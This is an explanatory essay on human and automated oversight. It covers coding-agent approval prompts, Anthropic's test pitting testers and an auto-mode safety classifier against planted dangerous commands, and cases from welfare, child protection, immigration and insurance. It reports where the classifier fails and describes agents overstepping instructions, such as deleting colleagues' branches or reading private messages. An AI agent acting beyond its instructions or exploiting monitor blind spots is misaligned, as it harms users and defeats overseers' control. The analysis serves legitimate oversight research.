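Users who approve everything do not necessarily trust the agent. In a study of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers not to treat repeated approval as a wish to let the system decide in future, since users may approve out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. Users may also supervise the agent by interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent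 more often.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that even careful programmers commonly approve agent actions without close review. Of 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often did so for at least one of seven kinds of action. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers reported their own habits, and some may not have wanted to admit to careless ones.

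### Plans and single commands

The gap between 3 per cent of prompts and 39 per cent of plans suggests that it matters how much of the agent's work the user judges at once (the *unit of review*). A plan usually arrives before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what she wants. A command arrives during the work, when she is likely to be busy with something else. It is written in technical notation, and its significance may depend on steps she didn't follow.

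The records cannot prove this, because plans and commands differ in content. Most commands are safe and give the user no reason to object. Plans include choices that sensible people disagree about, and a user who rejects a sound plan because she prefers another approach counts toward the 39 per cent just as much as one who spots a dangerous step. Users who ask for plans may also be the most inclined to argue with them.

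A plan also contains many steps. Suppose a user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to any one step, and rejects a plan if she objects to any part of it. If her objections are independent of one another, the chance that she rejects a plan of n steps is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 steps, that is 39 per cent. She would reject far more plans than commands without paying any more attention to each step.

The information on the screen could also explain some of the gap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such previews were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect previews and to review requests closely, but the result is also consistent with people reviewing more closely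 when they have something concrete to look at.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same actions, with the same planted errors, to some programmers as single commands and to others as a plan. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a related study of 48 people, found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5 per cent and that 81 per cent of participants preferred it. These results don't show whether people catch more dangerous actions when they review single commands or a plan.

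Even if people review plans better, they cannot find an error that the plan does not contain. For example, "Delete the old branches" may be a good step, but the later command may also delete colleagues' branches. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on high-level plans. Listing every step does not fully solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's actions.

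### One dangerous command per tester

Usage records do not show whether each request should have been approved, so Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

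Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode* on the same 1,053 commands. In auto mode, a second language model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding the testers to the check would therefore have stopped six more commands, while adding the check to the testers would have stopped 800 more.

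Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If people and the check made unrelated mistakes, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, since they caught 13.6 per cent of commands overall. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, which makes a person less useful as a backup to the check.

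The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a fall, but so might a difference between people, if those who reached 50 prompts did so because they clicked faster.

But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failures. If the 1,053 testers had kept to the early rate of 17 per cent, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands, only 36 more than they did. Shorter sessions or more breaks would still have left most of the commands unblocked. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened.

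### How far the test supports the claim

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

People can do better than this even when the stakes are low. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran another simulation without real consequences, with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 per cent of those the tasks required.

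Each prompt in that simulation described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. This may have helped people a great deal, but the session was also short, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command in a longer run of ordinary ones. The comparison gives some reason to think that better prompts would help, though it can't show by how much.

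High stakes don't guarantee careful review either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve.

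Anthropic was also studying its own product, and its announcement of the test results promoted auto mode as the new default. A company in that position can choose a test that suits its software and still report the results accurately. The check follows a list of actions to block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company, so it should do better on commands that are plainly on the list than on those that are harmful only because of what the user meant.

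Anthropic does not report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Independent results are less favourable. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when users had not stated their limits, the automated checks in three coding agents approved 54 to 93 per cent of out-of-scope actions, although the samples were small.

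Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures are suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Manual sessions may have gone wrong more often because the work was riskier.

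Despite these weaknesses, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large to dismiss. The result is good evidence that people clicking through existing prompts miss most of the clearly dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how well a careful programmer would do on her own project or how well the check handles ambiguous instructions.

### Letting software approve routine actions

Anthropic concluded that software should handle routine approvals. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or the employer had chosen otherwise.

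Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people and the check perform as they did in the test. Of every 1,053 dangerous commands, a person would then catch 6 that the check missed, or about one in 175. She would therefore have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one extra dangerous command. At five seconds each, that would take about 243 hours.

The prompts may also make people less safe by leading them to turn off protection altogether. Even an imperfect automated check is an improvement for users who start their sessions with no permission checks. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode for these users, but said it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the main risks with auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". Comparing auto mode with the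 average user is a sensible way to choose a default, but it does not show that every user should stop reviewing.

The check also makes a mistake that the user could correct. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, so asking her here would be more useful than asking her about the hundreds of harmless commands before it.

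Under Anthropic's arrangement, people still set the limits within which the agent works. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking them for approval. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. To follow this advice, a programmer has to recognise the risk before the session goes wrong and then read prompts more carefully than most of the testers did.

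Setting limits in advance is also harder than it sounds. In Yan's simulation, one group wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could set each kind to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than people who were asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

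### Designing agents around the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same problem. They argue that current agents make oversight worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say designers should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

The argument starts from what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. An agent's user wants to finish her task but is also supposed to check the software doing it. She is shown a lot of technical material quickly and approves it to keep the work moving. If the agent's makers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, they may produce agents that are better at getting approval from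 tired people.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the interface and the workplace. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the related changes together, instead of asking about each command. It could also require a proper check before a consequential step and offer alternatives. Employers could schedule breaks, move people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant errors and give people who miss one a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse when judging performance.

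One of their proposals is that the overseer should be someone who doesn't benefit when the AI's output is approved. This is hard to apply to coding agents because a programmer working alone both oversees the agent and benefits from its approved output, and most projects couldn't afford a second person to approve its commands. An employer could still assign a second person to approve the few actions that touch production systems.

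Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan in progress. They also argue against relying on better explanations, because explanations can be wrong and tired people may not read them. The experiments on written rationales partly support this argument.

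The paper's central claim about lasting harm has less support. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent happened within a session, so it could reflect temporary tiredness. To show that overseeing agents erodes skill, researchers would have to follow the same programmers for months and test them without AI. The paper relies instead on studies of other kinds of AI use and on users' own accounts. It also proposes a set of remedies but doesn't test them together. One of them, having people make their own judgment first, has had mixed results in experiments.

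Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues would let software check properties that need no human judgement, and would limit what an agent can do without approval. The two sides disagree mainly about what the human reviewer's role should be. Anthropic has taken routine decisions away from people and asks them to set limits, deal with exceptions and review high-stakes changes. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep making consequential decisions, with agents and working conditions that help them do it well.

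Anthropic's test cannot settle this, because it compared the automated check only with people using existing prompts. To test the alternative fairly, researchers would give some programmers batches of related changes, describe the effects in plain language, and plant dangerous commands that the check had missed. In the original test, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If a better design helped them catch half, people and the check together would have blocked 995 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 943.

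## Records and cases from government, insurance and immigration

Unlike Anthropic's testers, who had none of their own files at risk, welfare clerks, child-protection staff and insurance doctors review software outputs in real cases, where a mistake can deprive somebody of a benefit or leave a child in danger. Far less data about their work is public. Records from Poland and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, give some idea of how often staff departed from the software's proposals. For the UK Home Office, Canada's immigration department and the American insurer Cigna, there are accounts of how staff had to work, but hardly any figures on how well they reviewed the outputs.

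### Overrides in Polish job centres

The Polish tool that sorted job seekers into three categories used 23 pieces of information. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, staff recorded eight at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. They gathered the other 15 in an interview at the computer. The questions sounded open, but each had a fixed set of answers, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software then calculated a score and a category, which determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first category, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

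*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) studied how front-line staff oversaw the profiling tool. Staff were allowed to change the category it computed but very rarely did. An earlier paper by the same two sociologists, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argued that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal. Anyone put in the wrong category therefore depended heavily on the adviser to notice and correct the mistake.

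The advisers' reluctance fits other sources' reports of heavy workloads, a log of every change and trainers who warned against correcting profiles. But few overrides could also mean that the categories were usually acceptable. An adviser could also have influenced the category without overriding it. For example, if a job seeker has no car and looks after a sick parent, either could be the main obstacle to work, and the adviser's choice between the two answers might change the score. The records would then show that the adviser accepted the computed category, but not that she had helped to produce it. They would look the same if an adviser had found that none of the 22 answers described the job seeker.

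Even a perfectly accurate calculation would not have settled whether a category was right. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traced discrepancies that arose as officials and developers turned the law into an algorithm.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault produced wrong outputs that researchers could later identify. Call screeners at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. They have the caller's account and can look up hundreds of details about the family in official records. Since August 2016 they have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. One of its models predicts whether a child will live outside the home, and another predicts whether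 somebody will report the child again. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If the first model gives a child 18 or more, the case gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

After the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the real values. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. In the table, the "correct" score is what the models would have given with the right data, which may still differ from the child's true risk.

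| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |
| Correct score called for the label, whether or not it appeared | 71% |
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |

In the last two rows, screeners investigated nearly twice the share of reports when the displayed score was too low. If they had simply followed the score, the two shares would have been about the same, so they must have been using other information. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated stayed about the same even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

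The screeners took some account of the tool, unlike the radiologists who judged first in *Who Goes First?*, who mostly ignored theirs. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because staffing limits how many the county can investigate, but their selection changed. For reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

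This is stronger evidence of practical discretion than most experiments offer, because the screeners were experienced staff making decisions about real children. The fault produced many errors like those an experimenter might plant, but they were accidental, so the screeners had no reason to be on their guard. Social workers' later decisions provide a partial check on whether the screeners were right. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers who investigated the report offered services to the family in more than half of cases, compared with 15 per cent for other reports in that range.

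The screeners were better at spotting reports that were scored too low than reports that had the mandatory label by mistake. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, their sensitivity (d') was about 0.8, where a hit means investigating a report that was scored too low. For the mandatory label, a hit means closing a report that was labelled by mistake. Screeners closed 43 per cent of those reports and roughly 29 per cent of the reports that deserved the label, which gives a d' of about 0.4. Both values are modest, although screeners also have to consider things besides the predicted risk, such as any recent investigation of the family.

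Unequal effort may explain part of this difference. A screener could investigate a low-scoring report on her own authority but needed a supervisor's approval to close a report that had the mandatory label. Fear of leaving a child in danger would have the same effect. Even with the approval requirement, screeners closed a third of the reports that had the label.

### What helped the screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners succeeded mainly because they could still see the original records. When a score was calculated as if a family had no history, the screener could look up the actual history. The screeners also had time to read the records and had learned to do so before the tool existed. Officer A would need the same access, time and skill to catch the mistyped rent.

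The tool did not explain its scores, and it is unclear whether an explanation would have helped. If the screen had listed "previous reports: 0" beside the score, a screener who had just read about three previous reports would probably have noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that she might instead have trusted the list and not opened the records. As far as their account shows, the screeners resisted many wrong scores without discovering that the tool was broken. The county needed to know about the fault to repair the tool, even though a screener could make a good decision about one family without knowing about it.

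The study cannot separate these causes, because every screener had the score, the call and the records. It also does not show whether people who joined after the launch, and had never done the job without a score, would do as well. Still, it shows that trained staff with access to independent information can decide differently from the software in ordinary work, even when some of those decisions need a supervisor's approval.

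### Rejecting a recommendation at the UK Home Office

The UK's Home Office, which handles immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It described the tool to the ICO, Britain's information regulator, during a dispute over a request for information. The software applies "business rules", which include or exclude certain conditions, to a wide pool of records and recommends what immigration action staff could consider next. A rule might pick out people whose last appeal has failed and recommend that an official consider removing them from the country. The Home Office says this saves staff from searching for the next record, so they can spend more time on casework.

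Privacy International, a campaign group that has studied documents about the tool, reports that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. The group asks what would stop staff with demanding targets and a backlog from simply accepting recommendations, since scrutinising and rejecting one takes so much more work.

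The written explanation is very similar to Officer A's essay requirement, though it may be much shorter. The time limits affect officials who change their minds. Suppose an official accepts a recommendation on Monday, then receives a medical report on Thursday that makes it look wrong. She may no longer be able to change her acceptance, though she could still have changed a rejection. The reason could be practical, since colleagues may start the next step as soon as she accepts.

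The Home Office's best defence is that IPIC only recommends actions to consider, so a person still has to decide whether to take them. A bad recommendation mostly wastes time if that person reads the whole file, but it could decide the outcome if she treats the earlier acceptance of the recommendation as a sign that a colleague has already checked the case.

A lawyer quoted in Privacy International's announcement of its complaint about the tool says that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons, and that the tool plays a part in decisions about people in immigration detention. Those officials apparently did not have to give reasons, so the lack of them doesn't prove carelessness, but without them nobody can tell afterwards which acceptances were careful. An auditor could read the explanations for rejections and judge whether they were sound, but might be unable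 to distinguish an acceptance made after an hour's work from one made after two seconds.

Privacy International filed the complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data by IPIC and by a second tool, which reviews electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the complaint is 94 pages long and that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the algorithms. The complaint contains Privacy International's allegations, not findings against the Home Office. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the systems that the government was testing or using, and called it opaque.

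### Canada's Chinook spreadsheet

Chinook is the least automated of these systems. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides visa and permit applications, uses it to display information from its main case system in a spreadsheet. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, IRCC says that the tool contains no AI for making decisions and does not recommend decisions. If so, officers who use Chinook are not confirming or rejecting an AI output, but the tool is still relevant because it changes how they see a case and how much work each response takes.

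It includes a refusal notes generator, which supplies wording for an officer's reasons. The user guide, as quoted by Meurrens on Immigration, says the generator is for "general bona fide refusals", meaning refusals based on doubts about whether the applicant's stated purpose is genuine. It tells officers to write an individual note if the generated one does not match their reasons, and says that the tool does not replace reviewing the documents. These instructions are sensible, but the generator makes a standard refusal quicker to record than an unusual one. For example, an officer who doubts one bank statement in an otherwise convincing application can write a note about that statement or use generated wording that nearly fits. If she uses the generated wording, the applicant will not learn that a clearer statement might have solved the problem.

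The Canadian government denies that Chinook influences outcomes. In an answer to a question in Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, it says that officers always make the decision and give the reasons for it, "not the Chinook spreadsheet", and that the tool does not alter the way decisions are made. An officer may have made every decision, but given what experiments have found about anchoring, it is harder to accept without data that the tool did not alter how officers decided. IRCC could test this by comparing refusal rates and reasons for similar applications processed with and without the tool.

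### What the Federal Court of Canada decided

Refused applicants have asked the Federal Court to examine Chinook, but the court has mostly examined the decisions themselves. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the officer had reached the decision with the help of AI. Justice Brown held that the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to review whether it was fair and reasonable, according to CILA, a Canadian association of immigration lawyers. To rule otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance".

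The Federal Court of Canada went into more detail in *Mehrara* (2024), which concerned a refused study permit and a related visa. The applicants argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's discretion and that they knew too little about its role. The court found the refusals unreasonable on other grounds. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the officer's reasons did not match the applicants' evidence, which was enough for Justice Battista to decide the case. He did not think the record had to include the officer's working notes, the tool's risk indicators or the underlying spreadsheet. According to Meurrens, he also affirmed that using Chinook does not breach procedural fairness.

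Under these rulings, an applicant can win by showing that the reasons do not fit the evidence, but not merely by showing that the officer used Chinook. This gives applicants a remedy, as *Mehrara* shows, but it may not catch an officer who barely looked at the file and then added generated reasons that happened to fit. Material such as working notes and the spreadsheet might reveal this, but the court in *Mehrara* considered it unnecessary.

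The rulings therefore show little about how much discretion officers have in practice. When the court says that an officer made the decision, it is identifying who exercised formal authority. In *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), IRCC says that an earlier case, *Ocran*, supports its position that decisions processed with Chinook are as defensible as any others. The court in *Ocran* upheld a refusal that an officer had processed with the tool. That one case shows that an officer using Chinook can reach a reasonable decision, but not how often officers do.

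### Cigna's batch denials

The most detailed account of a review process concerns the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. If a doctor billed for a test that the list did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial. The denial then went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for a signature.

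Former employees said medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds. According to internal records, medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Spending one minute on each would have taken more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

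The system was worth using partly because reviews were fast. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a careful review cost $200, a screen that made medical directors read each file would have made these denials cost more than they saved.

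Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. For the nerve test, that means about 890 appeals a year and nearly 17,000 denials that nobody would look at again.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description incorrect. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

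The company gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides summarised their case. The company said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. Nobody can read all that information in 1.2 seconds, so the company's description and the 1.2-second figure cannot both be right. At 15 seconds per claim, the 300,000 denials would have taken medical directors about 1,250 hours instead of 100.

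Cigna has a better argument about accuracy, since a quick denial may still be correct. If the coverage policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a longer look at the claim may add nothing. A former Cigna executive who helped create the list told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. But a diagnosis code leaves out much about the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary, but an outside doctor who later read his records found the test justified.

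### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed. Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that this had happened, because doctors used the system and signed the denials. The judge found it unreasonable to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

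The judge reached a similar conclusion about a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny a request as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm. However, he was deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. He did not find that the reviews averaged 1.2 seconds, and Cigna can still dispute that figure.

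Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves because, according to Cigna's summary, they could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs who sued over it, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had none. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system but presented no evidence for this.

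By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, after a third left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the two sides were questioning witnesses jointly with the parties to a similar case in Connecticut. They asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a larger class of patients, and to allow further arguments on that request until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. On that schedule, no court will rule on how long the reviews took until well into 2027 at the earliest.

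The Californian judge focused more on the review process than the Canadian judges did, largely because the plans and state law specified who had to decide. A patient could therefore have a valid complaint even if the denial was medically correct. The Canadian applicants asked the court to set aside particular refusals, so it mainly considered whether those refusals were reasonable.

### How these cases came to light

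These cases don't show how common one-sided screens are, because each became public for its own reasons. Allegheny County disclosed its fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such faults are not unusual but are rarely disclosed. Journalists obtained Cigna's internal records, and campaigners studied Home Office documents. Chinook reached the courts because it was used in decisions that people wanted to challenge. Other bad screens may stay hidden for years, and fair, well-designed ones rarely lead to a lawsuit or a leak.

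PxDx may not be unique. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems had existed in various forms throughout the industry, and the former executive who helped create Cigna's list said that his team had built one at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare said that its technology for fast coverage decisions complies with the law, but did not directly say whether it used a similar system. A regulator could find out how common such designs are by asking every insurer for its review times and the steps needed to approve or overturn a denial.

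Individual cases also do not show what the same staff would have decided on a different screen. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. A reviewer from outside the company later overturned it. More time with the file evidently does not guarantee a different answer, and the reviewer's employer may matter more than the screen's design.

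Cigna could have measured the difference by sending a random sample of PxDx denials through its ordinary review and having outside doctors check the same claims. With 400 claims, it could have estimated a disagreement rate of 10 per cent to within about three percentage points. At $300 each, the ordinary reviews would have cost $120,000, or 5 per cent of what Cigna expected to save in a year on the nerve test alone.

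## What reviewers, employers and designers report

Usage logs and court files rarely show why a reviewer agreed with the software, so researchers and regulators have asked people in workshops, consultations and inquiries. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, so first-hand accounts of the work are valuable. But these accounts cover only what people notice and are willing to say.

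### Twelve graders check an AI

Faas and colleagues, whose workshops produced the screens with no accept button, recruited 12 people who had graded student work before. Six were computer science students and six were psychology researchers, most of them PhD students. They met in groups of three for two sessions of two hours each.

In the first session, participants checked the work of an AI grader. They received 82 answers to two exercises, the points a language model had given each answer, and a printed sample solution. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later called this approach unachievable and inefficient. One participant blamed the layout for it, saying it looked so much like an ordinary exam that it triggered old grading habits.

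The groups then discussed checking only some of the answers. They wanted to look at those with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse, or at students who would fail because of a harsh mark. Their feelings influenced these choices. One participant had looked for undeserved full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away: "if I did not change it, they would have more points". Another member of the same group had looked for students the AI might have wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more. If graders follow such feelings, they will correct harsh marks and leave generous ones alone.

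### What the graders wanted from a screen

In the second session, each group drew its ideal screen on paper. All four groups included ways to sort or group the answers. Three asked for confidence scores, and one participant wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". Participants also wanted the screen to show how the AI had reached its marks, for example by highlighting the parts of an answer that most affected the mark. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another added a penguin that danced when a student answered well.

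Faas and colleagues relate these wishes to the SMART model of work design, a theory of what makes work satisfying. SMART stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Checking a variety of exercises makes the work more stimulating, and a separate area for borderline fails gives it meaning. Mastery requires a clear role and feedback on one's performance. Autonomy is control over when and how to check. The Board of Shame meets the need for contact with other people, while filters and progress bars keep the demands tolerable.

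Improving one of these characteristics can harm another. For example, a screen that counts the unchecked answers gives feedback, but it may overwhelm a grader or tempt her to check everything again. A friendly, human-like AI might make the work less lonely but also make the grader less critical.

The theory gives a plausible reason to care about boredom, since a bored grader will probably check less carefully. But the workshops collected discussions and drawings, not a count of the grading errors that participants found, so they cannot show that any of the proposed screens would help people find more errors. Without an accept button, a grader who only presses "finish" at the end also puts into effect every mark she has not looked at, which is risky unless she chose the right answers to check.

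### Three months of the same work

A twenty-minute study is too short to show how people feel about oversight once it becomes routine. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's replies. The researchers attended the weekly staff meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

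The tutors found the work manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it. They disliked its repetitiveness, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and not knowing whether their feedback changed anything. For the last few weeks, the researchers gave them a new screen with six changes. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing conversations with colleagues gave them a sense of community. They were still unsure whether their feedback mattered.

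The tutors' doubts were well founded. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so the course used it to update the assistant only once. A better screen could not have given the feedback more influence, though it could have told the tutors what happened to it. The researchers call this a problem of oversight rather than interface design.

The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot establish how much the new screen helped. The tutors may have liked the filter partly because it was new. Still, the study shows that an unpleasant feature of oversight can last for months and remain after a redesign, which a single workshop could not have shown.

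### Answers to the Dutch consultation

Regulators have asked a wider range of people, though in less depth. In March 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority used *Consultation meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision making* (2025) to invite companies, organisations and experts to comment on its draft guidance. Its five-page summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), covers responses from public bodies, foundations, companies, trade associations and academics.

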